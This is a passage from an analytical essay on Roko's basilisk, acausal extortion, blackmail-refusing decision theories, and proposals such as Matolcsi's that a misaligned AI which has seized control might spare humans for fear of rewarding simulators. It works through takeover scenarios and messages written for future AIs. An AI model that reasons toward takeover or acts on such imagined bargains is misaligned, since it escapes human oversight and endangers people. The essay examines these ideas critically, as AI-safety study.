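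This shared interest defeats the claim that the possibilities cancel exactly, but it covers only acts that affect whether anyone builds powerful AI at all. Much of what a person could do also affects *which* AI gets built, and there the possible AIs' interests conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's work raises the chance that powerful AI is built by 0.001 percentage points, but also shifts 0.01 points from a cautious project to a hasty one. Even if the cautious project receives the entire 0.001-point increase, her work makes its AI 0.009 points less likely to be built.

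The writer replied that an AI might regard a slightly different version of itself as practically the same being. The other party answered that if a person can only alter the AI slightly, the AI has no reason to threaten her. The writer said that the AI would probably care about even tiny differences in its chance of controlling the future. That is plausible, but any rival that lost from those differences would care about them too.

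People who tell the story disagree about what the AI demands. In Roko's version, it demands money for reducing the risks to humanity's survival. The 2026 essay concludes that a rational person persuaded by the argument would speed up AI progress, and mentions that an alignment researcher, whose job is to make AI safe, might resign. Someone who obeyed the second AI could easily be defying the first. This is a case of complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons on both sides that we can't weigh.

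Another anxious forum user thought that rival demands made things worse. If one being wants you to order vanilla ice cream and another wants chocolate, you may suffer whichever you order, but your choice doesn't change the risk. A being also gains nothing by threatening people who can't tell what it wants.

### Why carry out the punishment?

Once the AI exists, everyone has already helped or failed to help, so punishing people would use up resources without changing the past. Yudkowsky calls this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk, but not a decisive one, because most theories that let agents cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma also challenge this objection.

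His more important point concerns bluffing. The AI would most like people to expect the punishment and help, and then not to spend anything on punishing those who didn't. Even under an acausal decision theory, it gains by following through only if people's fear depends on whether it really would. Let *a* be the probability that a person expects punishment if the AI is going to punish, and *b* the probability that she expects it if the AI isn't. If B is the value to the AI of the help her fear would produce, and k is the expected cost of punishing her if she doesn't help, following through is worthwhile only if

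(a − b) × B > k

Alice has read Bob's program, so for her *a* is near 1 and *b* is near 0. For someone who has only read about the basilisk online, *a* and *b* seem practically equal, because the story is the same whatever the AI eventually does. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, argues similarly in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) that simulating an AI in enough detail to make a specific, conditional deal with it would take an enormous brain, and that vaguely imagining one is not enough.

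A commenter there objected that the AI might still punish people if this made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. Nobody replied, but the inequality partly supports the objection. If the AI would gain a million times as much from a person's help as it would lose by punishing her, *a* needs to exceed *b* by only a little more than one in a million. But we would still need a reason to think that *a* exceeds *b* at all.

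The worried writer replies that a person needn't understand the whole machine, only the simple argument on which its decision about punishment depends, and that this argument is the same in both minds. But we don't know that the AI would act on the argument. It could understand the argument without accepting it, and the argument that punishment wastes resources is just as simple. The writer concedes that if the AI can logically discard the case for punishing, the human who found it sound was mistaken. So to have Alice's kind of knowledge, a person would have to know which argument wins, which is the point in dispute.

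The writer also suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people only in a small, random share of possible worlds. But this also makes the policy weaker. If the AI punishes one refuser in a thousand, it uses a thousandth of the resources, and anyone who foresees the policy faces a thousandth of the risk.

### A policy of refusing

Another answer is to adopt a policy of refusing all such threats. Someone known to give in attracts more threats, and a threatener who expects a refusal has no reason to make one. The Alignment Forum article says the best general response is a credible commitment never to give in, but acknowledges that nobody has formally worked out a decision theory that guarantees freedom from blackmail.

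In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the policy of refusing blackmail a theoretical basis. An agent who follows their theory considers what would happen if her decision procedure gave each possible answer, including how that answer would affect anyone who predicts her by reasoning about the procedure. Such an agent would refuse blackmail, so a blackmailer who can predict her refusal doesn't try.

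Yudkowsky has also described a partial refusal. Two people can divide $10, but get nothing unless they agree. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than

5/6 × $6 = $5

so the other person does no better by demanding more than a fair share.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, rejects the policy. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, with no effect on any future blackmailer. Schwarz thinks she would be insane to refuse. People who refuse may seldom face blackmail, but she already faces it, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He adds that someone too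 proud to submit gets the same protection without a new decision theory. He also argues that no theory does best everywhere, since someone might set out to punish the people who follow it.

Schwarz's objection has less force against the basilisk, because nobody has received a demand. But his point about the environment still matters. Let r be the probability that someone with a policy of refusing suffers the punishment, and H how bad it is. Let q be the probability that someone with a policy of paying receives a threat, and c what it costs her to pay. If paying always brings safety, refusing is the better policy only if

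r × H < q × c

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to do $100,000 of damage, and people who would pay have a 50% chance of being targeted. Refusing is then better if r, the chance that a refuser suffers the damage, is below one in 200. For r to be that low, the blackmailer must be good at predicting who will refuse, or must usually be bluffing. If the punishment is a billion times as bad as paying, r has to be below one in two billion. The worse the threat, the less reassuring a policy of refusal is by itself. Against the basilisk, it has to be combined with the other two answers, which are reasons to think that r is tiny anyway and that complying doesn't bring safety either.

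One person's refusal may also change nothing if the AI can't tell individuals apart and must adopt a single policy for everybody. Suppose each person who gives in contributes five times the resources needed to punish one who refuses. A policy of punishing refusers is then worthwhile for the AI if more than one person in six gives in, whatever any particular person does. There is little sign that so many people would give in. People who describe the basilisk as a device for extracting donations have not cited anyone who used it that way.

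*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Soares and Fallenstein, describes a "retro blackmail" case in which a researcher uses a copy of an AI's original code to predict whether blackmail would work. The AI may rewrite itself to refuse, but the change may come too late because the researcher is predicting from the old code. The worried writer similarly fears that people may learn about the policy of refusal only after they have thought too much about the basilisk. But Roko's AI punishes people for what they did, not for what an old copy of them would have done, so anyone who hasn't yet given in can still refuse.

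The policy also assumes that the threatener's decision depends on how its victims would respond. DiGiovanni argues that agents have an incentive to limit this dependence. An AI might commit to a demand before it considers whether others will refuse, and two such agents could end up in a conflict that harms both. DiGiovanni also sees no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to all settle on similar enough ways of bargaining.

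Acausal extortion seems a more serious problem between AIs than between an AI and a person today. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried that this argument would no longer apply once AI existed. That worry is a good reason to study how AIs might bargain with one another, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey an imagined AI.

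### Granting the decision theory

Even if Roko was right about decision theory, and an AI could rationally carry out a threat because its victims had foreseen it, the probabilities would still be unsettled. The worried writer thought that responding to the basilisk almost certainly changed the chance of something significant happening by more than one in 1,000, or even one in 100. Another participant in the discussion put the chance of the punishment at about one in 10 billion, give or take a factor of 100.

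Neither figure comes from data. Even the lower one might justify a large sacrifice if the torture were bad enough, but it is an estimate of how likely the punishment is, not of how much obedience would reduce the risk. A person could accept everything Roko assumed about rational choice and still not know whether obeying would make her safer.

The writer argues for taking the danger seriously largely because no reply to the basilisk is conclusive. The writer fairly observes that LessWrong's users agree that the basilisk doesn't work but disagree about why. However, weaknesses in the replies are not evidence that the AI will exist. Someone could write a similar essay about an AI that punishes people for rushing its development, and none of the replies would be conclusive against that AI either. Assigning a probability of one in 1,000 because nobody has refuted the idea privileges the hypothesis.

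Raemon reported in 2023 that a new user worried about acausal extortion turned up on LessWrong about once a month. Explanations rarely satisfied them, because each answer led to another special case. Raemon suspects that many are caught in a loop in which worrying about the threat feeds their anxiety, and suggests sleep, exercise, a couple of long conversations with a friend, and professional help if the thoughts persist. This doesn't refute the argument, but the fear is poor evidence that such an AI will exist, because an anxious person would probably feel it either way.

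The threat could also come true because people believed it, if each person helped to build the AI for fear that others would build it anyway. In the discussion with the worried writer, one participant compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, but pointed out that the builders would first have to agree on an extorting AI, which would be an odd choice for frightened people. The writer replied that nobody would need to choose it, because an AI built for other purposes might adopt a policy of extortion by itself. If that were a real danger, it would be a reason to build such systems more cautiously or not at all, which is close to what Roko recommended in 2010.

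## Should an AI spare humans because kind simulators might reward it?

Some writers hope that an imagined agent could protect people instead of threatening them. An AI that had seized control of the world might suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who would reward it for treating humans well, and so it might leave people alive just in case.

This idea is harder to dismiss than the basilisk because its defenders have tried to say who the unseen agent is and why it would reward an AI for sparing humans.

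### From a public promise to ten planets

Rolf Nelson suggested the idea on a mailing list in 2007. He imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to achieve its only goal, calculating some number to 400 decimal places. Nelson proposed making a public promise in advance. If humanity built a friendly AI instead, he would ask it in about 2050 to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. He would switch the copy off before it finished the calculation if it set out to destroy mankind, but let it finish if it reformed and found a harmless method. A real rogue AI that had read the whole internet would know about the promise and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

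Nelson thought this had a low but non-zero chance of working. A later reader objected that a rogue AI might want to run any of countless calculations, and nobody could simulate every such AI. Another replied that simulating a random sample of the AIs that might have arisen would be enough, as long as each real AI thought it could be in the sample.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called this kind of effect *anthropic capture*. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) summarises it as an AI with easily satisfied goals behaving as it expects simulators to reward, because it thinks it may well be in a simulation. Easily satisfied goals matter because an AI that only wants to finish one sum loses very little by leaving people alone, while an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up all those it could have made from the Earth.

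Dávid Matolcsi's 2024 proposal is meant to work on the paperclip maker too. In his scenario, our descendants solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers want, and go on to control a large part of the universe. They simulate many societies on the verge of building powerful AI, so convincingly that an AI which has just taken over can't tell that its world is simulated. The AI passes the test if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs, otherwise leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it passes, the descendants reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe.

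Under Matolcsi's proposal, an AI that fails the test gets at most a server to run on. Nelson had threatened to switch such an AI off, but an AI might have a policy of refusing to give in to threats. Matolcsi therefore wants every simulated AI to be better off than if nobody had created it.

### Two thirds and one eleventh

Imagine 100 civilisations that build powerful AI, half of which succeed at alignment. In the other 50, an AI takes over the real world. Each of the 50 successful civilisations runs two simulations of a takeover, which makes 100 simulated takeovers. Altogether 150 AIs find themselves in control of a planet, and an AI that can't tell which of them it is should put the probability that it is in a simulation at

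100 / 150 = 2/3

More generally, if a fraction *s* of civilisations succeed and each of those runs *k* simulations, the probability is

(s × k) / (s × k + 1 − s)

This calculation uses the principle of indifference to treat the 150 situations as equally likely. Doing so is less arbitrary here than with the colours of a book cover, because there are definite AIs to count. The philosopher Adam Elga defended a similar step in 2004 with the story of Dr. Evil, who learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender in case he is the duplicate, but wasn't entirely comfortable with that conclusion.

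One critic of Matolcsi objected that Solomonoff's rule favours the real world. A program that generates a simulated AI's observations has to describe the real universe and then locate the simulation inside it, so it is longer than a program for a real AI's observations and gets less weight. Matolcsi replied that it takes no more information to specify where the simulators' computer is than where the Earth is. The simulators could also let life evolve on a real, distant planet and watch it from space.

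Now suppose that the AI wants as many real planets as possible and doesn't value simulated ones. If its world is real, sparing humans costs it one planet. If Matolcsi's descendants are running its world, sparing humans earns it ten. Let *q* be the probability of a rewarding simulation, and assume for the moment that the only alternative is the real world. Sparing humans is the better choice if

10 × q > 1 × (1 − q)

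which means that q must be more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If q is 2/3, sparing humans gains the AI an average of 6.3 planets.

### Simulators who reward the opposite

These numbers leave out simulators with other tastes. Let *r* be the probability that the simulators give ten planets to an AI that does *not* spare humans, and *b* the probability that the world is real. Sparing humans is then better only if

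10 × (q − r) > b

The rule d × S > c applies again, with q − r as the net probability difference. Simulators who don't care how the AI treats humans don't affect the comparison, because the AI earns nothing from them either way. If there are no indifferent simulators and r is 10 per cent, q has to be above 17 per cent instead of 9.

Suppose that the AI still gives a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation, and that every simulator rewards one policy or the other:

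| Share of simulators who reward sparing humans | q | r | Average gain from sparing humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 | 0 | 6.3 planets |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 3.0 planets |
| 52.5% | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.3 planets |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.50 | −3.7 planets |

So sparing humans makes sense only if the kind simulators have at least a small majority. Raising every reward to a million planets would bring the break-even point very close to 50 per cent, but it would also make sparing humans an enormous mistake if the unkind simulators were the majority. If the unkind simulators offered 20 planets and the kind ones offered ten, the kind ones would have to outnumber them by more than two to one.

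### Why would anyone pay for kindness to humans?

Soares had rejected such hopes before Matolcsi wrote. He grants that some copies of him are probably in simulations, though he thinks they matter little compared with the copies in ordinary physics. He sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. They could just as well reward it for achieving its own goals efficiently, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. He thinks people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well, which amounts to accusing them of privileging the hypothesis.

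Matolcsi replies that the AI would ask who would simulate this particular moment, when a species on one planet is about to build its first powerful AI. The obvious candidates are the future rulers of that part of the universe, who might be the species' descendants or an AI that replaced them. He thinks the descendants would have at least as much reason as such an AI to run these simulations, and probably more. The AI should therefore think its simulators are at least as likely to be friendly to humans as humans were to end up in control.

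Part of this reply rests on evidence about people's motives. People care whether other people live or die, and some say they would give up planets to save an Earth that isn't theirs. We don't know of anyone with a comparable reason to reward AIs for killing humans. Somebody made up the lonely being's wish for lit candles, but this evidence gives the AI a reason to think that q is larger than r, at least among simulators descended from the species they simulate.

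The rest of Matolcsi's case seems to rely more on salience. He calls the friendly descendants a "very salient hypothesis" and doubts that many other explanations are about as probable. But a hypothesis can be salient because someone has described it in detail. An AI with one detailed story about its simulators could neglect the alternatives, like the students who saw a pruned fault tree. One alternative is that someone might simulate takeovers to find the most ruthless AI and put it to work. Matolcsi lists the variety of possible simulators among the ways his plan could fail, but gives little reason to think the risk is small.

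One group of rivals does have a motive. A reader pointed out that an AI that had really taken over could run its own simulations, in which young AIs are rewarded for ignoring humans. If AIs usually beat humans, they would have far more resources for this than the human survivors. Matolcsi answered that the rewards take far more resources than the simulations. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that cares only about how many planets it has gains nothing by giving up more than one planet to win one. That seems right, and it is another reason to expect q to exceed r.

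### Does a published promise count?

Matolcsi published the proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence. If the AI reads that people close to building it promised to reward AIs for sparing humans, it should think it more likely that similar civilisations elsewhere do so. *Message to Any Future AI* goes further and tells any AI that reads it that it is probably in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and tests its benevolence to humans. It offers curious coincidences and "glitches" as hints.

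An AI can't use a promise to work out whether its own world is real, because a good simulation would contain the same promise. The promise is evidence only about whether successful civilisations keep their word, and the strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. People who are afraid of dying have a motive to make such a promise whether or not their descendants will honour it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone publishes such a promise in 90 per cent of the civilisations whose descendants would keep it, and in 60 per cent of those whose descendants wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises the probability that the descendants would keep it from, say, 10 per cent to 14 per cent.

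In the discussion, Wei Dai doubted that anyone could make a binding promise. He compared such a promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he gets rich, a vow he ignores as an adult. Matolcsi thought the adult would usually keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures, and the proposal requires no more than that. Dai replied that money matters less to people the more they have, but that people who want to fill a universe with good things may value the last planet as much as the first.

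Matolcsi worried that, a million years after everything had turned out well, he might no longer see why he should give up ten good planets, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. Roko's AI might likewise see no reason to carry out its punishment once it existed. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes a later variant, meant to motivate strong agents to protect weak ones. A critic made the same objection to it, writing that a powerful civilisation that no longer has an alignment problem has no reason to set up such tests.

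The young AI wouldn't know whether the descendants had kept their word either, so one commenter expected it to put the chance at one half. That figure comes from ignorance, not evidence, but Matolcsi's argument doesn't need one so high. If only one in ten of the successful civilisations keeps the promise, those five run ten simulations in total, against 50 real takeovers. The probability of being in a rewarding simulation is then 10/60, or 1/6, which is still above 1/11. The argument can therefore hold even if the promise is quite doubtful, provided that hardly anyone rewards the opposite behaviour.

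### What if success is extremely rare?

The number of simulations matters less than it seems. If each successful civilisation runs *k* simulations and pays *R* planets in each, and nobody rewards the opposite, sparing humans is worthwhile when

k × R > (1 − s) / s

The left side is the total a successful civilisation gives up, which is 20 planets in the example, though anything over one would be enough. Soares pointed out that an AI that cares about the outside world has no reason to care how many of its copies are in simulations. Matolcsi agrees about an AI that reasons perfectly in this way, but thinks the first AI to take over might reason more as people do, and so give weight to the probability of 2/3.

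The right side grows quickly as success becomes rarer:

| Fraction of civilisations that succeed | Planets each one must pay in total |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion |
| 1 in 4 × 10^22 | about 4 × 10^22 |

The last row comes from Soares. He assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, with a branch of reality for each outcome. A person who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance shouldn't conclude that it survives in 20 per cent of the branches that start from today. The outcome may already be practically settled, and the 20 per cent may only reflect our ignorance of which way. If survival would take 75 independent quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches have a share of

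1 / 2^75 ≈ 1 / (4 × 10^22)

The survivors could then hardly get one star for the people in the other branches, even if they traded away all the matter they had.

Matolcsi asked why the count should start today. A civilisation that split off from ours 200 years ago could run the simulations just as well, and its chances may have been much better. Another participant argued that 75 coincidences is too many even for recent decades, because quantum chance affects which people are born. If one researcher's life's work lowers the risk by one in ten billion, a single chance event 35 years ago changed the odds by far more than one in 4 × 10^22. Soares agreed that his figure was much more plausible over years than over decades, but added that civilisations that split off earlier have many more doomed worlds to rescue and less reason to care about ours.

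Sparing humans may also require the AI to give up more than one planet. The quickest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would kill everyone on it, so sparing people could delay the AI's expansion. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently beyond reach. If half of civilisations succeed, they can easily compensate the AIs for this loss. If only one in a billion succeeds, compensating the AIs for one year's delay would take a fifth of everything that civilisation owns.

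Soares also argued that simulators couldn't guess which of the immense number of possible AIs really arise, so a real AI could be nearly certain that it was real. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi persuaded him, while they were drafting the terms of a bet, that the simulators don't need to guess. They can look for real alien species that are about to build a dangerous AI and make their offer there.

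Soares then observed that nobody needs a simulation in this case, because the aliens could openly buy the surviving humans, or stored records of their minds, from the AI. He thinks imagining a sale gives a better idea of what to expect, because some buyers might be kind and others might want humans for strange reasons. The argument also depends less on imagined observers, since the AI would only have to think that it might one day meet a buyer.

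### What would more powerful agents want?

A more general version of the idea doesn't depend on any promise. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more agents whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. They might be simulators, gods, advanced alien civilisations or superintelligent AIs. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain some, and so would many versions of the multiverse. They could influence places beyond their reach by basing what they do elsewhere on predictions of how the agents there will act. An AI would then have a selfish reason, and perhaps a moral one, to follow their norms.

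These arguments make it more probable that some powerful agent exists, but they don't establish what it would reward. Bostrom expects the host to welcome an AI that is modest and cooperative, which sounds promising for humans. Yet he also considers the possibility that most of the host's members are AIs that escaped their makers' control. They might prefer that our AI escape too if such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, or that we solve alignment if they tend to end up with competing goals. Nobody knows which is the case, so the existence of a host doesn't settle whether q is larger than r.

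An essay from early 2026, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, sets out the assumptions in order, with each depending on the ones before it. The members of the host must be rational, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Those preferences must also give us a reason to comply, and a superintelligent AI must be able to discover them. The essay describes several kinds of advanced civilisation that would not take part. Some might hide from one another, sleep for billions of years until a colder universe made computing more efficient, or not care what happens elsewhere.

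Even someone certain of living in a simulation would need to know its purpose to decide how to act. Hanson has argued that people who suspect they are in one have some reason to enjoy the present, make themselves amusing to watch and worry less about everyone else. *A testable framework for AI alignment* specifies a different purpose. It would have an AI believe that the simulation exists to develop humanity, so that the AI expects rewards for protecting people. That may be a useful way to shape an AI's behaviour, but it provides no evidence that the simulators have this purpose.

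Matolcsi thinks we are probably in a simulation ourselves, for much the same reasons he offers the AI. He tentatively concludes that this shouldn't change how we live. If his descendants are running our world, they are testing the AI and may expect nothing from us. His only guess about what simulators would want from people is ordinary morality.

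## When is deep uncertainty a good reason to take an unseen agent seriously?

People who argue for obeying a punishing machine, or for trusting a kind simulator, often appeal to how little anyone knows. They are right that the universe may contain things nobody has imagined, and that any estimate of an unseen agent's probability could be badly wrong. A person is under *deep uncertainty* when she can't list all the possibilities, or can't give firm probabilities to those she has listed. Someone wondering what powerful beings might exist is certainly in this position, unlike a roulette player, who knows every number on the wheel and how often each should come up.

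### Where the doubt should go

A list of possibilities should end with a *catch-all hypothesis*, an unspecified "something not on the list", with some probability reserved for it. In the fault-tree experiments, "all other problems" was the catch-all, and most people gave it far too little probability.

Suppose the Largeville police have real evidence against three suspects and give them probabilities of 50, 30 and 15 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for somebody else. They then learn that they had overlooked a second entrance to the alley, and raise this catch-all to 40 per cent. The three suspects now share the remaining 60 per cent, and fall to about 32, 19 and 9 per cent. Mortimer Snodgrass is one of roughly a million people in the catch-all, so his probability of guilt rises from one in 20 million to one in 2.5 million. That is eight times higher, but he is still no more likely to be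 guilty than everyone else in the catch-all, and still not worth investigating.

Someone who decides she has been too sure about what exists should give more probability to powerful agents that nobody has described. The agent in any particular story gets only a tiny share of that increase, and so does an agent with the opposite preferences. She also can't base decisions on the general possibility that some undescribed agent exists, because she would have no idea what the agent wants.

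Startling evidence often favours the catch-all too. Suppose the known explanations together have a probability of 99 per cent, and something happens that had a one-in-a-million chance under each of them but a one-in-ten chance under something unknown. The probability of the catch-all then rises from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. The one-in-ten figure is uncertain, because nobody can really say how probable an event is under a hypothesis that nobody has stated. When the sky opens in blue fire, Yudkowsky's Muggle should conclude that something she hadn't thought of is going on. The fire also makes the mugger's claim to have strange powers more probable, but it is poor evidence about how many people he would save for five dollars.

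### When a tiny estimate can't be trusted

A tiny probability usually comes from an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for scientific reports that call a disaster extremely unlikely. Let X be the disaster, and let A be the claim that the argument for safety is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. The reader needs

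P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

P(X) ≈ 10^−9 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−6

The risk is a thousand times as large as the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The estimate is a poor guide to the risk whenever the second term is larger than the estimate.

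A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Physicists make serious mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium.

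One of their examples concerns a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsound. The argument did have a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, but if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had escaped them would be around to make the argument. Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, below 10^−12 per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger.

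Independent arguments help, because one may hold where another fails. The main safety analysis of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider gives three. Such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge. And if they were dangerous anyway, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists behind that analysis spoke of a probability below 10^−40, which is more confidence than even three good arguments justify.

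All this seems to help the mugger. A person who puts his story at 10^−301 because it takes 1,000 bits to describe should surely give a higher probability than that to a mistake in her theory of priors. But the formula has to apply to the net probability difference, d, and not just to the agent's existence:

d = (d if A is sound) × P(A) + (d if A is unsound) × P(not A)

If the argument against the mugger fails, many strange things become more probable, including beings who would do the opposite of what he says. The second term gives her a reason to pay only if she has reason to think those errors favour paying. Ord and colleagues make much the same point about dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it.

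Doubt about an argument can also raise a probability only so far when many rivals have an equal claim. A million rival stories can't each have a one in 1,000 chance of being true, whatever is wrong with the arguments against them, because the total can't exceed 1. This is why one in a million is a trustworthy figure for Snodgrass. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a computer model that puts an incumbent's chance of re-election at better than 999,999,999 in a billion. The writer would be much less confident of that result, since the model may be wrong. Because the race has only two candidates, all the probability taken from the incumbent goes to the challenger.

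A collider is more like the two-candidate race. X covers every way the machine might destroy the Earth, and leaving it switched off prevents all of them. People therefore know that the doubt counts against switching it on, even if they don't know how much.

### A range that includes zero

Someone who can't settle on one probability may have an *imprecise credence*, a degree of belief represented by a range of probabilities. Hájek pointed out in 2000 that this can block Pascal's wager, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If the range for God's existence includes zero, wagering has only finite expected utility at zero but infinite expected utility at every other probability in the range, so the range as a whole doesn't require them to wager. Pascal's remark that reason can't decide whether God exists might support a range from 0 to 1.

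Rinard replied in 2018 that if God might or might not have existed, a rational person's range of probabilities for God's existence cannot include zero. With zero excluded, the wager works as well as it does with a precise probability.

That is a plausible rule for one god, but it doesn't address rival gods. Suppose the Christian-favouring god and the sceptic-favouring god each have a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000. Neither range includes zero, but unless the two probabilities are linked, their difference, d, could be anything from about −0.001 to 0.001, a range that does include zero.

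What she should do then depends on her decision rule. A permissive rule excludes a choice only if some alternative is better for every probability in the range. With large stakes, it would let her light the candle or leave it unlit, and a difference of a couple of dollars wouldn't change that. A cautious rule compares each choice's lowest expected utility across the range. If the good response has the same range of probabilities whether or not she lights the candle, the two lowest values differ only by the candle's price, so she should keep her money. This is sensible, but a storyteller could exploit the cautious rule by describing a terrible punishment for refusing. That would lower the worst case for refusal in her mind, unless she remembers that something equally terrible might follow from complying.

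DiGiovanni raises a further difficulty, *unawareness*, in essays from 2025. People haven't thought of many of the possible consequences of their acts and have only a very vague idea of others, so they can hardly give each one a probability. DiGiovanni concludes that we often can't say which of two acts is better in expectation once we count all their effects on the far future. This extends the problem of complex cluelessness, and it doesn't favour obeying an unseen agent, however large the stakes.

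### Large stakes and weak evidence

These arguments don't work against every warning about a large danger. Yudkowsky complained in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that people had started to dismiss arguments as Pascalian merely because the stakes were high. He thinks Pascal's wager fails because the probability is tiny and rival gods offer opposite payoffs for the same act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that worries about artificial intelligence are not a Pascal's mugging, because the probabilities that worried experts claim are far from tiny. It compares these experts to the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. People often have to decide using only rough, contested judgements, but someone still has to give reasons for those judgements, because anyone can claim a high probability.

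Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the opposite warning in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). When the evidence is weak, a very high estimate is more likely to reflect an error than an exceptional opportunity. In a simple version of the argument, the true values of such opportunities follow a bell curve around zero with spread *s*, and the estimate has a typical error of *e*. The value to expect is then

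estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose s is 1 and the error is as large as the estimate. An estimate of 1 is then worth 0.5, one of 10 is worth about 0.1, and one of 1,000 is worth about 0.001, so more extravagant claims give weaker reasons to act.

This result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes enormous values practically impossible from the start. If the probability of larger values falls only slowly, the adjusted figure can keep growing with the claim. Karnofsky's argument therefore seems much stronger for charities, which we can compare with many others, than for a being unlike anything we have observed.

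Kent, a physicist, criticised some of the collider safety reports around 2000. One published bound on the risk of destroying the Earth was 2 × 10^−5, which still allowed an expected loss of about 100,000 living people. But Kent doesn't want every such hypothesis to paralyse us, and proposes a more demanding test in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026). Before letting an expected value sway us, we need at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a "horizon scan" of other hypotheses that might matter as much or more. The upper bound stops anyone from winning the argument by claiming a larger impact, and the scan directly counters privileging a hypothesis.

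Kent applies the test to a proposal of his own. Physics beyond quantum theory might make far more powerful computers possible, and he would prefer humans to discover that physics before artificial intelligence does. He puts the chance that a new kind of quantum measurement will lead to such computers in the medium term at 1 per cent. He also asks whether an early discovery by humans would make a good future more likely. That seems the hardest of his questions, because an early discovery could also produce dangerous machines sooner. An argument for taking an unseen agent seriously must also put its lower bound on d.

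### Should we send messages to extraterrestrials?

Extraterrestrial civilisations are unseen agents that we have much better reason to take seriously. Astronomers know that planets are common, and on at least one of them, Earth, a species evolved that builds radio telescopes. But nobody has detected another civilisation or knows whether one would help or harm us.

Some people want to attract the attention of an extraterrestrial civilization anyway, which they call METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence). SETI is the search for signals from others. The best-known message left the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974 for a distant star cluster. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) mentions a more recent one that will reach the planet GJ 273 b in 2029.

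Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, write the value of sending a message as

p × M + B − C

where p is the probability that somebody out there detects it, M is the expected value of the response, B is any side benefit, such as public education, and C is the cost. M is positive if the possible help outweighs the possible harm and negative otherwise. They decline to estimate either p or M. The estimates they collect for the number of civilisations in our galaxy range from one, meaning us, to 10,000. Even with 10,000, the nearest would probably be about 2,500 light years away.

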